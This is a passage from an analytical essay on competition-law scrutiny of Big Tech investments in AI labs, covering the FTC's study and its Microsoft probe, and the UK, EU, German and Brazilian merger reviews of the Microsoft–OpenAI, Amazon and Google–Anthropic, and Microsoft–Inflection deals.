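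The two Republican commissioners voted to publish the report but dissented from the section on possible harms. Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, advised readers to skip that section or "read it with tremendous skepticism", because a quick study of three partnerships could not support predictions about the industry. The criticism is fair, and the staff had said nearly the same, but it does not affect the findings on contract terms. Ferguson also wrote that the agency must ensure that the largest technology companies "do not control AI innovators in order to blunt any potential competitive threats", a concern similar to Montoya's.

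Holyoak (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, thought the report left "no doubt" that Google, Amazon and Microsoft play significant roles in shaping AI markets. She suggested also studying whether contracts between these companies might restrict free speech.

### The investigation of Microsoft

The FTC has not publicly challenged any of the three partnerships since then. Its main related work is a broader antitrust investigation of Microsoft, which began under Khan. Fortune (2024) reported in November 2024 that the agency had sent the company a demand, hundreds of pages long, for information about cloud computing, software licensing, security and AI. Unlike the 6(b) study, this investigation could lead directly to a lawsuit.

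FTC officials investigating Microsoft asked its rivals about the company's exclusive right to run OpenAI's models on its cloud and about its share of OpenAI's revenue, according to Holmes in *Microsoft’s AI Software Sales, OpenAI Deal Targeted by FTC Probe*. Microsoft has since given up the exclusive right and accepted a cap on its revenue share.

Ferguson became chair in January 2025 and kept the investigation going, as Fortune (2025) reported that March, and by early 2026 it had widened. Bloomberg's *FTC Ratchets Up Microsoft Probe, Queries Rivals on Cloud, AI* (2026) reports that the FTC sent demands to at least half a dozen competitors, asking whether Microsoft bundles AI into Windows and Office and makes them harder to use on other clouds. Montoya objects to this type of conduct, although Bloomberg does not mention the closing of the Bing interfaces.

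About a third of the questions in the original demand to Microsoft focused on AI. They reflected a concern that the company had canceled some of its own AI work after investing in OpenAI, and so removed a potential competitor. According to the 6(b) documents, executives at one unnamed provider agreed in a meeting that it made no sense to spend twice on generative AI when they had already invested in a lab. If the FTC could show that Microsoft dropped a serious project for this reason, it would have better evidence of lost competition than Montoya's examples. Microsoft could answer that it has since developed its own models, and that the October 2025 terms leave it free to do more.

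John Lopatka, an antitrust scholar at Penn State who co-wrote a book on the government's 1990s case against Microsoft, told ProPublica that conduct it had reported followed "a very familiar pattern". But a lawsuit was still only a possibility in June 2026, when Feiner reviewed the investigation in *Microsoft could be the next Big Tech antitrust target*.

The FTC is also looking at the labs, for different reasons. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reported an investigation in September that also covers METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. The October subpoenas to the two labs sought records on AI safety incidents, according to *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* (Stanciuc, 2026). These inquiries are not evidence that the agency is pursuing the investments.

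### The companies' reply

Microsoft responded to the 6(b) study by arguing that partnerships between independent companies promote competition and speed up innovation. When the staff report came out, the company said its support had enabled one of the most successful AI startups in the world. Much of this is true. OpenAI and Anthropic needed more computing than they could have paid for with their own revenue, and both now sell products that compete with those of their investors. The FTC staff found that cloud providers were by far these labs' largest sources of money and computing. This finding supports Microsoft's claim to have funded a competitor, but it also helps explain why a lab might accept terms it disliked.

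OpenAI evidently disliked some of the terms of its contract with Microsoft. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in June 2025, about two weeks before Montoya's article, that OpenAI executives had discussed accusing Microsoft of anticompetitive behavior and asking federal regulators to review the contract. OpenAI then needed Microsoft's agreement to restructure, and the two companies were negotiating over it, so the idea may have been mostly a bargaining tactic. Even so, the threat would give OpenAI leverage only if regulators might object to the contract. OpenAI made no public complaint, and in October Microsoft supported the restructuring and gave up its right of first refusal.

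## Merger reviews outside the United States and proposals for wider oversight

Authorities in Britain, Germany, Brazil and the European Union had to decide at least whether each deal counted as a merger, while the FTC staff could describe the partnerships without classifying them legally. Vaithyanathan (2026), in *Why Merger Law Misses Frontier AI's Ownership Structure*, counts eight AI deals that competition authorities in four jurisdictions have reviewed since late 2023, nearly all of which they found to be outside merger law.

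### The UK test

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can review a deal only if it creates a "relevant merger situation", which has three conditions. Two businesses must come under common ownership or control. The target must also have enough UK turnover (the threshold was £70 million in 2024), or the two firms must together supply at least 25% of some product or service in the UK. If the deal has already closed, the CMA must send it for an in-depth investigation within four months of the closing date or of the material facts becoming public, whichever is later. The CMA has to decide whether a deal harms competition only if the deal meets all three conditions.

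UK law has three levels of control. The lowest is material influence, where an investor can affect how another firm behaves in the market, for instance because it can veto the firm's plans or provides supplies the firm depends on. The next is de facto control, where the investor can determine that behavior without owning a majority. The highest is legal control, which usually comes from holding most of the votes.

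The law firm Macfarlanes explains that a move from one level to the next can count as a new merger, even if the investor has been involved for years. This is because once influence becomes control, the firm can no longer refuse the investor and go on competing. The CMA admits that there is no "bright line" between influence and control, so it looks at how the relationship works in practice as well as at the contracts.

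### Microsoft and OpenAI

The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) dates Microsoft's material influence to its first investment of $1 billion in July 2019, and Microsoft accepted this. The CMA had not thought that investment worth investigating, because AI was at a much earlier stage and OpenAI sold nothing in the UK. In February 2023, Microsoft briefed the CMA on its new $10 billion investment. The CMA again did not investigate, because Microsoft probably had material influence already and the new terms did not change that. It was by then far too late to review the 2019 investment.

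The only remaining question was whether Microsoft had moved up to de facto control of OpenAI. The CMA took it up in December 2023, the month after Sam Altman's dismissal and return.

The evidence of Microsoft's influence over Altman's dismissal and return was mixed. OpenAI's board gave Microsoft less than an hour's notice before announcing the dismissal, and its reasons had nothing to do with the partnership. Microsoft then hired Altman and offered jobs to OpenAI's staff, and the CMA thought he might not have returned without this support. But most of the staff had also threatened to resign, in a petition that they and OpenAI's executives organized themselves. Microsoft heard about the proposed new board members through Altman and did not have the final say on them. The CMA concluded that Microsoft was "an influential actor, rather than a driver of these events".

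Microsoft had few formal rights over OpenAI's management and could not appoint a director. Its influence came mainly from computing power and intellectual property. As OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider for years, Microsoft could put significant pressure on the lab, and this exclusivity made it harder for OpenAI to work with companies that used other clouds. Microsoft also had an exclusive license to most of OpenAI's technology. In early 2023, OpenAI approached Microsoft about working with a developer whose software competed with a Microsoft product, but the collaboration did not go ahead, for a reason omitted from the published decision.

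OpenAI's account changed during the inquiry. It first told the CMA that Microsoft had neither influence nor control over it. In September 2024, it described levers that Microsoft had over five critical inputs and gave examples of Microsoft using them. OpenAI was by then planning a restructuring in which Microsoft had some bargaining power, so it had a motive to stress Microsoft's pressure. However, the CMA found support in internal documents for much of what OpenAI described.

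On the other hand, OpenAI chose its own research and models, made a deal with Apple, and launched a business version of ChatGPT that, according to Microsoft, competed directly for Microsoft's customers. In October 2024, OpenAI raised $6.6 billion from investors including Thrive Capital, SoftBank and Nvidia. In January 2025, Microsoft exchanged most of its exclusivity for a right of first refusal, and OpenAI announced Stargate, a data center venture with other partners that planned to invest $100 billion initially.

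On March 5, 2025, the CMA decided that Microsoft had "a high degree of material influence" over OpenAI but could not control the company's policy, so there was no new merger to review. The CMA added that its decision did not clear the partnership of competition concerns, which it had not assessed.

The looser terms came six weeks before the decision, and the CMA gave them particular weight. A company under investigation has a reason to reduce its control, although OpenAI's need for more computing would explain the change equally well. TechRadar's *UK regulator clears Microsoft’s $13bn deal with OpenAI after lengthy delay* reports that some critics saw political pressure on the CMA to favor economic growth, and notes that the decision came a day after the inquiry's launch. The one-day gap is a formality, since the CMA had been gathering evidence for 15 months. The published evidence is enough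 to explain the result without politics, but the CMA removed so many details as confidential that outsiders can't fully check its judgment.

### The European and German reviews

The European Commission applied a stricter test to the same partnership. EU merger rules require one company to gain lasting control over the other, not just influence. Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition chief, said in a speech republished by IEU Monitoring (2024) that Commission officials had been studying Microsoft's position since before Altman's dismissal. In June 2024 she announced that Microsoft had not acquired lasting control. "So we are closing this chapter, but the story is not over," she said, as quoted by PYMNTS.

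The Commission then turned to ordinary antitrust rules, which cover companies' behavior whether or not they have merged. Fortune (2024) reported that the Commission asked Microsoft's rivals whether the exclusivity clauses in Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI hurt competition. Vestager considered AI partnerships good for competition in principle, but thought exclusive rights could entrench a strong company's position.

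No public case against the clauses seems to have followed. Vaithyanathan's August 2026 survey lists Commission cases against Meta over rival AI assistants' access to WhatsApp and against Google over its use of publishers' content, but none about Microsoft and OpenAI. By then, the two companies had given up most of the exclusivity themselves.

German merger law, like British law, covers cases where one company gains influence over another without controlling it. But the Bundeskartellamt's *Cooperation between Microsoft and OpenAI currently not subject to merger control* concludes that Microsoft had gained its influence over OpenAI by 2021 at the latest, before OpenAI did substantial business in Germany, and had not increased it since.

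The British and German reviews reveal the same gap. An investor can gain influence over a lab while it is too small to interest the authorities and keep that influence when the lab becomes one of the most important in the world. Neither authority could then act unless the investor increased its influence. The Bundeskartellamt said it would have to review the matter again if Microsoft's influence grew.

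### Amazon, Google and Anthropic

The CMA ended its review of Amazon's investment in Anthropic on September 27, 2024 without deciding whether Amazon had material influence. The CMA's *Amazon.com Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) gives size as the reason. Anthropic's UK turnover in its last financial year was below £70 million, and the CMA found that the two companies did not together supply 25% of any product or service. The CMA said that a computing contract can create material influence if it makes a lab dependent, and that Amazon's right to consult with and advise Anthropic's managers could contribute to such influence. Amazon denied having it. Its spokesperson said the investment helped "spur entry and competition", according to the Jersey Evening Post's *Competition regulator clears Amazon’s partnership with AI firm Anthropic*.

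Similar deals may be easier to review in future. Since January 2025, the CMA has also been able to review deals in which one firm supplies a third of a UK market and has UK turnover above £350 million, and the other, however small, has some link to the UK. A large cloud provider could plausibly meet that test, but the CMA would still have to show that the deal gave it at least material influence over the other firm.

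The CMA went further in Google's case, deciding on November 19, 2024 that Google did not have material influence over Anthropic. Google had no votes or board seat. It could consult and advise Anthropic's managers, but other investors had the same or similar rights, and their interests did not necessarily match Google's. Anthropic bought computing from both Amazon and Google, sold its models through several channels and raised money from many sources. According to the CMA's *Alphabet Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024), the two companies were in frequent contact, mostly about technical matters, and their internal documents did not show Anthropic deferring to Google. Anthropic's turnover was also too low to meet the turnover test for a merger review.

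This is the best public evidence that Anthropic was independent of Google, and it is stronger than the ownership terms alone because the CMA read many internal documents. But it describes 2024, before several later investments. The CMA also looked at one investor at a time, and counted Amazon's presence as a reason to think Google's influence was limited. That approach is sensible for deciding whether Google controls Anthropic, but it can't measure a lab's combined dependence on a few large cloud providers.

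The CMA learned of Google's consultation rights only in April 2024, while it was looking into Amazon, although the first version of the side letter granting them dated from October 2022. This delay is a fairly good practical argument for making companies disclose such terms, whatever one thinks of the rights themselves.

### Microsoft's hiring of Inflection's staff

In March 2024, Microsoft hired almost the entire staff of Inflection AI, a small lab that made the chatbot Pi, including its co-founders Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan. Microsoft paid for a non-exclusive license to Inflection's technology and for a promise by Inflection and its shareholders not to make claims over the hiring, but it bought no controlling stake. It told the CMA that it had no interest in buying the whole company because it already had a chatbot, Copilot.

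The CMA treated this as a merger. Under UK law, a business is a set of activities and need not be a separate company. A lab's technology quickly becomes obsolete without the people who develop it. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024) states that hiring a team with the relevant know-how may be enough for a merger, even if the buyer takes nothing else. In this case, the team and the license together let Microsoft continue Inflection's plans for consumer products.

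When the CMA calculated shares of the UK chatbot market in this case, it counted ChatGPT as Microsoft's because Microsoft had held influence over OpenAI since 2019. Microsoft and Inflection's combined share was above 25%, and Inflection contributed at most 5 percentage points of that. A finding of material influence can therefore have legal consequences in a later deal even when the CMA can't act on the original investment.

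The CMA found that it could review the deal, then cleared it in September 2024. Pi had few UK users and had trouble keeping them. Competitors could easily copy its features and did not see Inflection as a serious rival. Inflection's business products were at an early stage, and potential customers saw no advantage in them over established products.

Germany's Bundeskartellamt also considered the hiring a de facto takeover but dropped the case because Pi had too few German users, according to its *Taking over employees may be subject to merger control in Germany* (2024). The European Commission had announced in September 2024 that it would not take a decision.

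Brazil reviewed the deal much later. On May 13, 2026, its competition authority, CADE, used its power to call in smaller deals and ordered Microsoft and Inflection to file a notification, although their Brazilian turnover was below the mandatory threshold. José Levi, the commissioner in charge of the case, reasoned that a young lab's main assets are often its staff and intellectual property, so the arrangement followed the economic logic of an ordinary acquisition. Baumert (2026) reported that July, in *Brazil clears Microsoft-Inflection AI deal after Tribunal required notification*, that CADE had cleared the deal without restrictions.

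At the same session, CADE dismissed a case about Microsoft's investment in the French lab Mistral, in which Microsoft held less than 5%. It also dropped a case about Google licensing technology and hiring staff from the chatbot company Character.AI, partly because so much time had passed. It stressed, however, that such deals could affect competition and that its decision did not mean automatic approval of future ones. It opened investigations into two more Google deals, with Windsurf and Hume AI. A separate CADE case about Amazon and Anthropic was not decided that day.

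So merger law covered the hiring of a struggling lab's staff more easily than an investment of more than $13 billion in the leading lab. This makes some sense, because Inflection's team now worked for Microsoft and OpenAI's did not. But it fits poorly with the view that regulators should choose which deals to review by how much they threaten competition.

### Calls for wider oversight

In January 2024, seven civil society groups asked the CMA to investigate Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI. Foxglove's *Microsoft’s “partnership” with OpenAI* lists them as the British legal campaign group Foxglove, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, the Mozilla Foundation, the Open Markets Institute, the Balanced Economy Project, Article 19 and Rebalance Now. Foxglove argued that Microsoft had forced OpenAI's board to take Altman back and then appointed an almost entirely new one. The CMA's evidence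 does not support this claim. The groups were right that the partnership deserved an investigation and that Microsoft had influence over OpenAI, but they overstated what Microsoft had done.

A second submission that May, published by Article 19 (2024), cited the Google search case as a lesson. The groups argued that enforcers should have acted early to keep search open, because a monopoly defended by partnerships is difficult and expensive to undo.

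Sander McComiskey, writing in the Open Markets Institute's newsletter in August 2024, called for "aggressive scrutiny" of partnerships and investments. He argued that modern antitrust laws had always allowed this, but enforcers had got into the habit of looking only at formal mergers. He thought Britain was more likely than the EU to bring a merger case against Microsoft because Britain's legal threshold is lower. He was right about the law, but the lower threshold did not help because Microsoft had already crossed it in 2019. He also noted that the institute's November 2023 report had called for unwinding such arrangements.

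Vaithyanathan, an analyst at the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert writing in a personal capacity, considers extending merger law or creating new advance rules to cover dependence that builds up through several smaller deals. She thinks authorities could then step in while a lab's dependence is still forming. She also reports proposals, without naming who made them, to bar cloud providers from developing competing AI models and to stop chip designers from investing in AI companies. These proposals resemble the separation that the Open Markets Institute called for in 2023.

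Montoya has not made any of these proposals in any known text. Her support for the advance-notice duty in the Google search case comes closest.

### Objections and the reply

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, the think tank that opposed the ban on Google's AI investments, also opposes wider rules, as does Jonathan Barnett, who criticized early investigations. They argue that the investor and the lab remain separate firms, that nobody has proved harm, and that broader rules could deter ordinary investment.

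The reviews give good support to the first point, at least for Google and Anthropic. The second is weaker than it sounds. In the three partnership cases, the CMA stopped before assessing harm, so the lack of a finding partly results from the limits that the critics want to keep. The British and Brazilian authorities did examine a deal's effects in the Inflection case and found no likely harm to competition, but one case about a weak lab is not much evidence either way.

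Vaithyanathan concedes the third point, that a test broad enough to cover dispersed influence would also cover ordinary investments. If consultation rights had been enough to require a review in the Google case, several of Anthropic's other investors would have needed one too, and most of them have no cloud or AI business to protect.

The advocates reply that waiting also has risks. A lab chooses its cloud and chips while it is small, and by the time an authority can prove harm, the lab may find it very expensive to switch. OpenAI's history partly counters this argument, since the company won back much of its freedom without a court order. But it did so after becoming valuable enough to attract other investors and suppliers, and a weaker lab might not have managed it.

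A narrower reform could address the gap that the British and German cases exposed. The law could let an authority reopen an early investment once the lab has become large enough to matter, but only if the investor is also a major supplier or competitor. Most financial investors would not be affected. Cloud providers, however, would be unsure for years whether their deals would be reopened, and some might offer small labs less money or ask for better terms.
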